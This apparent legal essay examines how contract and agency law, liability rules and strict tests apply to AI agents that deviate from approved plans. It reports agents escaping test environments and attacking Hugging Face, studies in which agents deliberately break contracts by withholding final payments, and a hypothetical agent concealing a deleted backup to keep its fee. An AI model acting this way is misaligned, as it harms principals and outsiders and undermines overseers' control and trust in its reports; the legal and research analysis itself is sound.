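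Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, relies heavily on penalties that fall on the agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an assistant authorized to spend $100 to send a document overnight. If he spends $150, he owes his principal the extra $50. The prospect of paying helps to keep him within his authority, and the payment reimburses the principal if he exceeds it. Software cannot pay, so the loss stays with the principal or moves to another person or firm.

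Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to handle many such errors. A bank can often reverse a mistaken purchase through a chargeback, and a seller's system will refuse a purchase that exceeds the buyer's credit limit. Refusal is the better protection because a chargeback may leave the seller with a loss it did not cause. However, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the client.

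Desai and Riedl return to the subject in a longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), which treats agency law as a list of harms to prevent and looks to software engineering for ways to prevent them, instead of imposing on software the rules made for people. A card with a $100 limit prevents overspending, as the threat of liability does with the assistant, but more reliably. This approach is persuasive for spending, where the limit is a number that a bank enforces. The transfer to the cleaning service is harder to control this way, because no intermediary has to approve it unless the company has set one up.

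### The firms behind the agent

If the agent can't answer for a deviation, a claimant has to find a person or firm that can. The candidates usually include the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product, and the user, who in most of the examples so far is also the principal. One company may fill all three roles, as when a developer tests its own agent.

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its website chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and got no refund.

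In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found the airline responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

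Moffatt's case was easy in several respects. The chatbot had only given information, a screenshot preserved the wrong answer, and the loss was the difference between two fares. Even so, the decision came nearly 15 months after Moffatt applied. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal also had to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. A firm that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a stronger defense.

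California has since barred the kind of defence Air Canada raised. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts dates the change to 1 January 2026 and describes it as shifting accountability to those who built, modified or deployed the system.

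The statute removes a defence but does not assign liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, and they can argue that others were at fault. After the transfer of the customer records, the developer could blame the deployer for giving the agent access to outside services, the deployer could blame the company for a vague plan, and the company could blame them both. None of them could blame the agent, which is an improvement, but the company might spend a long time finding out what share of the loss it has to bear.

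The European Union has gone further for some victims, with a directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software will count as a product however the supplier delivers it, and that providers of AI systems will count as manufacturers. A court will be able to presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it should disclose. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that liability extends to firms that sell a product under their own brand and to anyone who substantially modifies it.

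Little of this would help after the database migration. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the company. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless people use that data only for work, and ActuIA notes that it doesn't cover lost money. The company's customers are natural persons, but sending their records to a cleaning service neither destroys nor corrupts them. The customers would probably have to show something like a medically recognised psychological injury, or rely on data protection law.

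The directive also applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December. Countries are adopting it at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had taken significant steps by late October, while Spain was at an early stage. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft.

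A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after incidents with AI agents, including calls to settle who is responsible for harm during testing, before there is a product to sell. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided on reviving the liability rules. Britain is further behind, as its Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software and AI but does not expect to report until late 2027.

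### When the firm can't pay

Liability influences a firm only as far as the firm can pay. Shavell examined this limit in a 1986 article on what he called the judgment-proof problem. An injurer is judgment-proof if its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause. It then has too little reason to take care, avoid dangerous work, or buy insurance.

Suppose that a vendor's agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and that a safeguard costing $6,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $10,000 of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying. But the vendor's incentive to buy it depends on how much the vendor itself could lose.

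| Who would have to pay | Most it could lose | Expected saving from the safeguard | Worth $6,000 to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor with $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| A start-up with $50,000 | $50,000 | $500 | No |
| A rich vendor whose contract caps its liability at $20,000 | $20,000 | $200 | No |
| The agent | $0 | $0 | No |

On these figures, a vendor needs at least $600,000 at stake before the safeguard pays for itself. The start-up also has too strong an incentive to be in the business. Without the safeguard, it causes $20,000 of expected harm a year but expects to pay only $1,000. If its work is worth $8,000 a year more than it costs to do, the start-up makes money while society loses $12,000 a year.

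The vendor with capped liability could pay large damages, but its customer has agreed to limit them. Such caps are common in software contracts, often at about the amount the customer paid over the past year. A vendor that earns $20,000 a year from a customer can't also take on $20,000 of expected loss for that customer unless it raises the price, and some customers prefer to keep the risk and pay less. But under the cap, the vendor gains only $200 by installing a safeguard that saves $10,000. A customer who accepts the cap should probably also require the safeguard in the contract, which means deciding on precautions beforehand instead of relying on the threat of damages to encourage them.

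Insurance can restore the missing incentive, though the start-up won't volunteer for it. Full cover would cost at least $20,000 a year, twenty times what the start-up expects to pay without it, because most of the cover benefits victims whom it could never have compensated. If the law required cover, and insurers could check for the safeguard, the fair premium would fall from $20,000 to $10,000 once the start-up installed it. The $6,000 would then be well spent. (The start-up would still lose money and would have to close, which on these figures is the right outcome.)

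Insurers may exclude losses caused by AI, which would leave the start-up with only $50,000 at stake again, and its customers may not know. Italy has made insurance more useful to victims where it exists. A decree in force since 30 September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, lets anyone harmed by an AI system claim directly against a liability insurer and creates a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut. The victim still can't recover more from the insurer than the policy covers.

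### People who never approved the plan

The customers whose records went to the cleaning service never saw the company's plan. One factor in Section 241 is the benefit that the injured party reasonably expected from the contract, and outsiders like these customers expected nothing from a contract they had never heard of. The materiality test can therefore miss their losses entirely. A deviation might harm thousands of them while benefiting the principal, whose database is now cleaner. An agent might also do the same harm without deviating, by carrying out a plan that permitted the transfer.

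Agency law deals more with outsiders. Riedl and Desai describe the rule of apparent authority, under which a supplier that signs a large order with a vice-president of operations can hold the company to it even if she exceeded her instructions. Without such rules, a principal could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with agents. AI agents can bring this problem back by hiding whom they work for. Some bots book restaurant tables to resell the reservations, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to charge except the bot's developer, if it can identify them.

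The restaurant chose to take a booking, but Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, had no chance to refuse to deal with them. Such a victim never signed anything, so liability caps don't bind it, but it also has no contract to sue on. It has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract, or hope that a public authority will act.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of misleading people about safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed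 publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state has also asked for any profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order to change how the company develops and tests its models, and these remedies could matter more. Such an order can require precautions before the next test, so it doesn't depend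 on setting the right penalty for past violations.

### Giving the agent something to lose

Some scholars would make the AI system itself the missing counterparty by giving it legal rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that sufficiently advanced systems should be able to own property, make contracts and bring claims. They argue that a system that can profit from lawful dealings with people has a reason to continue them. Desai and Riedl, who cite their work, reject the comparison with people and insist that AI agents are fundamentally software.

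Suppose an agent had its own account with $10,000, and a court could order payment from it. The account would compensate victims up to $10,000 whatever the agent's goals, but it would deter the agent only if the agent cared about the balance and could foresee which acts would reduce it. Current agents don't reliably care about their balance, and a copy that runs for one afternoon may have no use for savings. An agent that misunderstands its task also won't foresee the loss.

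If the agent did care about the money, contract law would work somewhat better. An agent due a $500 fee on completion would have something to forfeit, so circumstance (c) would apply and a court would have a reason to excuse a small mistake. But the agent would also have Oliver's conflict of interest, because if it stood to lose the $500 by reporting the deleted backup, it would have a reason not to report it.

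The fund has a different weakness. If the agent's own liability replaced the vendor's, the vendor could deliberately create judgment-proof injurers by putting only $1,000 in each agent's account, leaving victims of a $50,000 loss without the other $49,000. The agent's account should therefore add to the liability of the firms behind it, not replace it. It would then serve much the same purpose as a deposit or an insurance policy in the vendor's name.

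Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, take the opposite approach and keep the agent as an object. They address what they call the legal attribution gap. Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to enter a network, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each agent and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Contracts and other legal instruments, in a form that software can apply, would govern the agent. The system would evaluate the agent's acts against these instruments and current law as the agent works.

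A principal might use an instrument like AULA to forbid transfers to any firm that the plan doesn't name, and the check would then stop the customer records from leaving. Under AULA, somebody could also revoke the agent's authority altogether. Revocation would limit what the agent can do next, even if the agent doesn't value its authority and the threat of losing it doesn't make the agent more careful.

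The design is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a formal account of possible attacks among their open questions. They also list participants outside the framework among its limits, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment may well be one of those participants. A check also has to recognise a deviation before stopping it. This should be easy when the agent transfers money to a firm the plan doesn't name, and much harder when it substitutes a library that it describes as equivalent.

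With registration, a victim would at least know whom to sue, which the restaurant with the empty table might not. But the person on the register might still be unable to pay. A registry could address this by refusing any agent without adequate insurance, much as many countries do with cars. The start-up with $50,000 would then have to insure against the whole $1,000,000 loss before its agent accessed anyone's database.

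## Do AI agents share the norms that tell people what is material?

Insurance can pay for a material deviation, but somebody still has to recognise that it was material. Judges and business people can usually do this because they share an understanding of much that no contract spells out. To apply section 241 of the Restatement, a judge has to know what benefit the injured party "reasonably expected", which depends on what people in that position normally expect. The judge also has to compare the breaching party's conduct with standards of good faith that the section does not list. Cardozo also weighed a term's purpose, which few specifications state.

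Sometimes the whole dispute depends on trade custom. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, discusses *Stewart v. Newbury*, an old American case in which a contractor worked for a foundry under a short letter contract. The contractor claimed that, by custom, it should receive 85 per cent of the payments due at the end of each month. The foundry refused to pay before substantial completion, and the contractor stopped work. The foundry had failed to pay on time if the custom governed, but under the usual legal default nothing was due yet, and the contractor breached the contract by walking out.

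Sharing a norm can mean knowing it, applying it to particular facts as human judges would, or being disposed to act on it. An experienced contractor usually does all three, but an AI agent can do one without the others. An agent might know that companies dislike outsiders holding their customer records, yet classify the cleaning service as a tool rather than an outsider. Or it might classify the service correctly and send the records anyway to finish the migration. A principal can supply missing knowledge in the plan and correct a misapplied norm with examples, but neither will help much if the agent isn't disposed to follow the norm.

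### Guessing the missing clause

A reader who knows commercial norms should be able to infer a missing clause from the rest of a contract. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested this by hiding a clause in each of three real contracts. In one, a tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock it had produced based on a forecast. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

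The 465 lay readers chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges did so 59 per cent of the time. Six language models averaged 88 per cent. The lawyers did worse than the lay readers on the question about the bottles. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company would owe money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one these parties had made.

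On this evidence, a model may well be better than a typical lawyer at working out what an ordinary business document leaves unstated. But the test was easier than an agent's work in one respect, because the readers only had to choose from a list. In a separate test on 145 agreements, models had to write the missing provision themselves. Another model graded these provisions and accepted 61 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when the models had seen only a description of the dispute.

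The models did much worse on unusual terms. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60 per cent, below the 68 per cent the models achieved with no contract. The models had evidently relied a good deal on what such contracts normally provide. A larger test used 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026. The models recovered 93.6 per cent of the hidden clauses that matched the usual market or legal default, but only 59.8 per cent of those that departed from it. If every clause belonged to one group or the other, the overall score implies that about 22 of the 119 departed from the default and accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the errors.

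Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60 per cent is still higher than any human group scored in their tests. But the human readers saw only the three original contracts, so nobody knows how they would have done on the reversed ones.

The unusual terms in an approved plan most need protection. A principal doesn't have to tell an agent to copy a database before deleting it, but does have to tell it about a preference that most companies don't have, such as Kent's for Reading pipe. If the plan only hints at such a preference, a model that fills gaps with the normal term will tend to overlook it.

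Comparing several models can help find the doubtful cases. In the larger test, all six models agreed on 89 contracts and were right on 87 of them. A principal could have an agent check an unclear point with several models and ask a person only when the models disagree. That would miss the occasional odd term on which every model makes the same conventional mistake.

A custom particular to one firm or trade is even harder to recognize, because the document may not mention it. In the *Stewart v. Newbury* experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 and Claude 4 to assume the usual default. From the letter alone, each model estimated a 10 per cent chance that the parties had meant payment as the work progressed. Evidence from outside the letter made an important difference to the outcome. The models could use a custom only after somebody told them about it.

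### Would a model judge as people do?

Deciding whether a particular failure was serious takes more than knowing what contracts usually provide. The nearest evidence on how models decide comes from other legal questions. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short disputes about whether an insurance policy covered a loss. They worded the question in each dispute nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the loss was not covered. The answer stayed the same across all the wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute.

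That result is less serious than it sounds, because some of the nine wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too, and many of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the best of them, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. After the researchers adjusted its scale to fit the human answers, its answers to the plainest wording predicted the majority view of lay people 83 per cent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

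Some of the disagreements between GPT-4 and people were large. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's answers strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people favoured it.

AI models can give different answers to a legal question even when its wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time to pick the winner in 500 disputes based on real cases. The models sometimes changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question exactly, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

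Newer models seem more consistent, though not completely so. In their test on 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman asked each question twice, once about whether one party should win and once about whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time. A principal using a model to sort deviations could ask both whether a deviation was serious and whether it was trivial, then examine any case where the answers conflict.

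*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that eight models reproduced a pattern common among lay people, who think hidden fees are unfair but expect courts to enforce them. Most of the models resembled lay people more than legal professionals, so their judgments may be more useful for predicting what a principal expects than what a court would decide.

Other experiments compare models with judges directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said that the defendant's good or bad qualities influenced the judges somewhat but did not affect the model's decisions, which followed the law. In another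 experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply, models were completely consistent, while judges sometimes made mistakes.

Posner doubts that this makes models better judges, because law students apply rules rigidly too. Models also learn mostly from the official reasons that courts give, which may leave out what influenced the judge. Hardship, however, is part of the test for materiality. Cardozo considered the cruelty of holding the builder to every word, and section 241 explicitly lists forfeiture as a factor. A model that ignores sympathy where the law makes it irrelevant might still weigh hardship where the law requires it, so the war crimes experiment does not show how a model would have decided the dispute over Kent's pipe.

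There also isn't always a correct vote to compare it with. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a chatbot whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", and points out that asking the question that way assumes both that there is one right answer and that the model can find it. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein object that no experiment can check a model's reading of a legal text, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman's hidden clauses answer that objection for terms the parties wrote, but not for materiality, which is a judgment about consequences rather than a term that somebody can uncover.

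Seven judges split four to three over the Reading pipe, so it would be unfair to reject a model just for disagreeing with one of them. A fairer standard would be whether the model is uncertain about the same cases people are. An agent that would have approved the substitute pipe with complete confidence is more dangerous than one that would have approved it but flagged the substitution for Kent.

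### A price that nobody has to pay

An agent can agree with people about what a norm requires and still not follow it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tests what agents do when a contract leaves them free to disregard an agreed price.

In the experiment, a seller can adapt equipment for one buyer. Adapting it costs $8,000 and raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, so together they gain $4,000. Nobody else wants the equipment, and the parties have not fixed a price. Once the seller has spent the $8,000, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A seller that foresees this will not adapt the equipment. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

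An option to buy at $15,000 can solve the problem. If the buyer can't get the equipment any other way, it will buy an adapted unit, because it gains $22,000 − $15,000 = $7,000, but not an unadapted one, on which it would lose $5,000. The seller therefore adapts and earns $15,000 − $8,000 = $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and name its own price, it can pay $1,000 and gain $21,000. In theory, this renegotiable option protects the seller no better than no contract.

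People do not behave as the theory predicts. The economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had people play the game for euros in a 2011 study. Yao and colleagues then gave the same kind of game to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and instructed each agent to maximise its own side's profit. They ran 1,440 games across 96 business scenarios, five sets of terms and three pairings of the models. The table shows the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the equipment.

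| Terms | What happens after the seller's decision | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The buyer offers a price, but both sides know that $15,000 is a commonly quoted figure | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer pays $15,000 or goes without | 90.9% | 100% |
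| Renegotiable option | The buyer pays $15,000 or offers its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

The renegotiable option raised the share of human pairs with investment from 41.5 to 67.2 per cent, but it had no effect on the agents. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract gave people a benchmark for what each side was entitled to, even though the buyer could ignore it. Concern for the other party's payoff would not explain the increase, because the buyer is equally free to set the price without a contract.

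The agents gave no weight to that sense of entitlement, which is close to what section 241 calls a reasonable expectation. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues asked agents acting as buyers what they would offer for equipment that the seller had already adapted. No buyer offered more than $1,000. The commonly quoted price, the closest thing in the experiment to a trade custom, also made no difference to the agents, though there is no human result to compare this with.

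The agents understood the game. They answered every question about the rules correctly, and one seller explained that the buyer would do better to decline the option and offer almost nothing. They also weren't just repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. In games with different numbers, the buyer would use the option even on an unadapted unit, so adapting wasted money, and none of the 48 sellers did it.

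The instruction to maximise profit is an obvious possible explanation for the sellers' choices. Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half with the instruction and half without it, and stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. With or without the instruction, sellers still always adapted under the ordinary option, and never under the renegotiable one or with no contract. But removing that one sentence may not have removed the emphasis on profit, because the rules still set out what each side would earn, and one of the two wordings called those earnings profit.

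Several features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. Each pair played once, so nobody could earn a reputation or lose a customer. The agents dealt only with other agents and might treat a human seller differently. Only two model families took part, and the human results come from a different laboratory with different stakes. Also, a buyer that offered $1,000 broke no rule and followed its principal's instructions. Neither agent betrayed anyone, though they cost the two sides a possible gain of $4,000.

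### Agents that break their agreements

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that could break their agreements outright. In its test suite, ContractSim, one agent acts as a customer and another as a supplier, such as a caterer. They negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then the supplier delivers and the customer pays over 11 simulated weeks. Prices may fluctuate, ingredients may spoil and deliveries may go missing. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and were instructed to do as well as possible for their own side.

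The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. But unless the researchers prompted them, they included no clauses on what should happen after a shortfall, such as a deduction from the next payment. Like people, they wrote incomplete contracts and left the gaps for later.

To test how well the agents kept contracts, apart from how they negotiated them, Sajja and colleagues then gave them 180 ready-made contracts. The agents' partner was a program that kept each contract as long as they did. The agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically broke the contract by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. That earned it about 6 per cent more than a program that paid as agreed. Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce the breaches.

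These figures count every violation equally, so one missing dish counts as much as an unpaid final bill. A judge would call some of the breaches trivial, so the rate of material breach must be lower by an unknown amount. But a customer who has received everything and keeps the money has no defence under section 241, and lacks even Kent's complaint that the builder had installed the wrong pipe.

One supplier running on Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. It had compared the payment it would forfeit with the cost of performing. When an agent acts for a firm with money at stake, the threat of forfeiture can influence it much as it influences a builder. This works only if the customer holds back enough money until the end.

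When the researchers instructed the agents not to break the contract first, or told them about incentives such as future dealings between the parties, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, and the agents earned less. A firm that wants an honest agent can therefore prevent most breaches by adding a sentence or two to its instructions, but a firm that gains from breaches has a reason not to.

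### Good faith without a conscience

These breaches bear on circumstance (e), good faith, which seemed to have no clear counterpart in an agent. The Uniform Commercial Code defines good faith as honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The fair-dealing requirement concerns conduct, so a judge can apply it to an agent without deciding whether the agent has intentions. Withholding the last payment after full delivery falls below any reasonable commercial standard, regardless of the cause.

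Honesty in fact is harder to assess, since it normally concerns what a person believed. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, done with the help of a language model, Sajja and colleagues classified 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of the suppliers' as deliberate. If those classifications are right, Cardozo's protection for innocent mistakes would cover few of the customers' breaches. But written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why an agent acted. Posner similarly worries that the reasons AI judges state may not be their real ones. For most purposes, it would be safer to compare what the agent reported with what the log shows it did.

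A court might also learn more by examining the firm's good faith than the agent's. Suppose a firm's own tests show that its purchasing agent withholds the last payment in most contracts, and that one added instruction would nearly stop it. If the firm deploys the agent without the instruction, the court could assess the firm's good faith from that decision and would not need to determine whether the software had bad intent.

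The firm's choice of model could matter in the same way. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that a party ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that choosing a language model now involves a legal judgment on this question. He works for a company that sells legal software, so he has an interest in the question, but the ContractSim results give his claim some support. When the models acted as suppliers to the same cooperative customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the contract first in 16 per cent of games and Claude Opus 5 did so in 42 per cent.

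### Explicit terms and custom

In the hold-up experiment, every agent responded to the terms as theory predicts, so someone drafting a contract for them could forecast the result. People, by contrast, invested in 41.5 per cent of pairs when they had no protection and failed to invest in 9.1 per cent when they had plenty. The agents' predictability could be seen as making them better contracting parties, but it also meant that they could not gain, as people did, from a price that nobody had to pay.

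Both conclusions seem right, but ContractSim shows that explicit terms are not enough by themselves. Its payment schedules were clear, and the agents broke them anyway. Agents were predictable in the hold-up game, where the rules gave the buyer no way to break the ordinary option, but much less dependable in ContractSim, where they could choose whether to comply.

Long, detailed terms may also be hard for AI agents to follow. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) examines whether models can follow the standard American rules for legal citations, which are public and fairly unambiguous but extremely intricate. It cautions that if models cannot reliably follow rules like these, nobody should be confident that they will follow the law in general. A principal who tries to replace custom with a 200-page plan may find that the agent cannot reliably follow the plan either.

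Neither experiment tested how an agent treats its own principal, and an agent that squeezes a supplier may be serving its principal faithfully. For an approved plan, the experiments therefore show only that agents usually pursued a stated objective when it conflicted with an expectation that nobody enforced. The same conflict could arise in the migration, where finishing the job is the stated objective and the company may never have mentioned that it wants to keep its records in-house.

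Developers could try to give agents a better way to weigh unstated expectations. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach. Bargaining with all of them is usually impractical, so the system would use a simple rule for routine cases and simulate the bargaining when more is at stake. It would look for mutual benefit, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would have it predict what a community would punish. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring mutual benefit by multiplying together what each party gains compared with having no agreement.

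Multiplying the gains protects people whose interests could be outweighed if the gains were added. Suppose, with invented scores, that sending the records to the cleaning service gains the company 9 and its customers nothing, because the loss of privacy cancels the benefit of a corrected address. Cleaning the records in-house gains the company 5 and the customers 1. Adding the gains favours the transfer by 9 to 6, but multiplying them favours the in-house work by 5 to 0. The method also counts the customers, whom section 241 can leave out. But the agent has to estimate the gains itself. If it overlooked the loss of privacy and scored the customers' gain from the transfer at 1, the product would be 9, and the agent would send the records to the cleaning service.

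## Which tests replace materiality when deviations cannot be settled afterwards?

An agent that has to weigh everyone's gains will sometimes get it wrong, and one remedy is to give it less to weigh. Courts and regulators have long done this with people. In several fields they decide a narrow question, such as whether a document arrived by a certain date or whether a patient agreed to a particular operation, instead of how much a departure matters.

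### Six stricter tests

Parties can write a strict test into their contract by making an event an express condition, so that a duty doesn't arise unless the event occurs. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), a brokerage agreed to sublet office space to an accounting firm, but only if it delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work by 25 February 1987. That day the brokerage's lawyer telephoned to say the landlord had agreed, but the written consent didn't follow until March, after the accountants had backed out. A jury found substantial performance and awarded the brokerage $1.2 million. The New York Court of Appeals, which had excused the wrong pipe in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, denied the brokerage any recovery because an express condition requires literal performance and the phone call wasn't written consent. The justification is that the parties chose the condition,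 and a judge who softened it would be changing their deal. Under the Restatement, however, a court may excuse a condition that would cause disproportionate forfeiture, unless the event was a material part of the exchange.

Sales of goods are subject to a strict test, called the perfect tender rule, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Under section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer can reject goods that fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract. A buyer who ordered 50 blue chairs and received 49 blue ones and a green one can send back all 50. Section 2-508 softens the rule by giving the seller a right to cure. A seller who still has time under the contract can give notice and deliver again, and one who reasonably expected the buyer to accept the first delivery may get extra time. Cardozo's reason for treating goods more strictly than houses was that the seller gets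 the goods back and can sell them to somebody else.

In international trade, a buyer's bank often issues a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay the seller on presentation of certain documents. Any discrepancy on the face of the documents is a deviation, whatever the state of the goods. In *Equitable Trust v Dawson Partners*, an English case reported in 1927, a credit for vanilla beans required a certificate of quality from experts. The bank paid on a certificate from one expert, and the seller had shipped mostly rubbish. Lord Sumner held that there was no room for documents "which will do just as well", and the bank could not recover the money from the buyer. Bank staff can check documents but don't know the trade in the goods, so they cannot judge which discrepancies matter.

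People who act for others also have a strict duty. Section 8.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to act only within its actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. Even a well-meant act outside that authority is a deviation, because the agent is spending the principal's money and using the principal's name. But Riedl and Desai explain that actual authority includes implied authority, which covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An assistant given $100 to send a document overnight may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if he has reason to doubt the post, but not if his principal told him to use the postal service.

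Surgeons need the patient's consent. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead, skilfully and successfully. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that, except in an emergency, an operation without consent is unlawful, however good the surgeon's work or intentions. The rule is strict because the decision about her body was hers. A jury could consider harm, benefit and the surgeon's good faith only when setting damages, not when deciding whether he had done wrong.

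The last test comes from safety regulation. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of an American nuclear plant can make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unless the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. These include more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already evaluated in the plant's safety report, and the possibility of an accident of a different type. The operator makes this assessment itself but must keep a written evaluation that inspectors can check. Nobody has to show that the change did harm, because the rule is meant to stop dangerous changes before they cause an accident.

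### Does strictness follow the missing assumptions?

If the materiality test depends on four assumptions, we might expect the law to become stricter wherever one of them fails. The table shows whether the six tests fit this pattern.

| Strict test | Can judgment wait? | Can money or repair make up for the harm? | Is the other side answerable? | Do the parties share norms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express condition | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
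| Perfect tender | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, among merchants |
| Letter of credit | Only briefly: the bank has days to decide | Yes, if somebody can collect | Often not: the seller may be abroad | No: the bank doesn't know the trade |
| Agent's authority | Often | Often | Yes | Mostly |
| Surgery | No: the patient is unconscious | Often not | Yes | Not about what a patient wants for her own body |
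| Nuclear plant changes | No | Not after a serious accident | Not for the full cost of one | Largely, among engineers |

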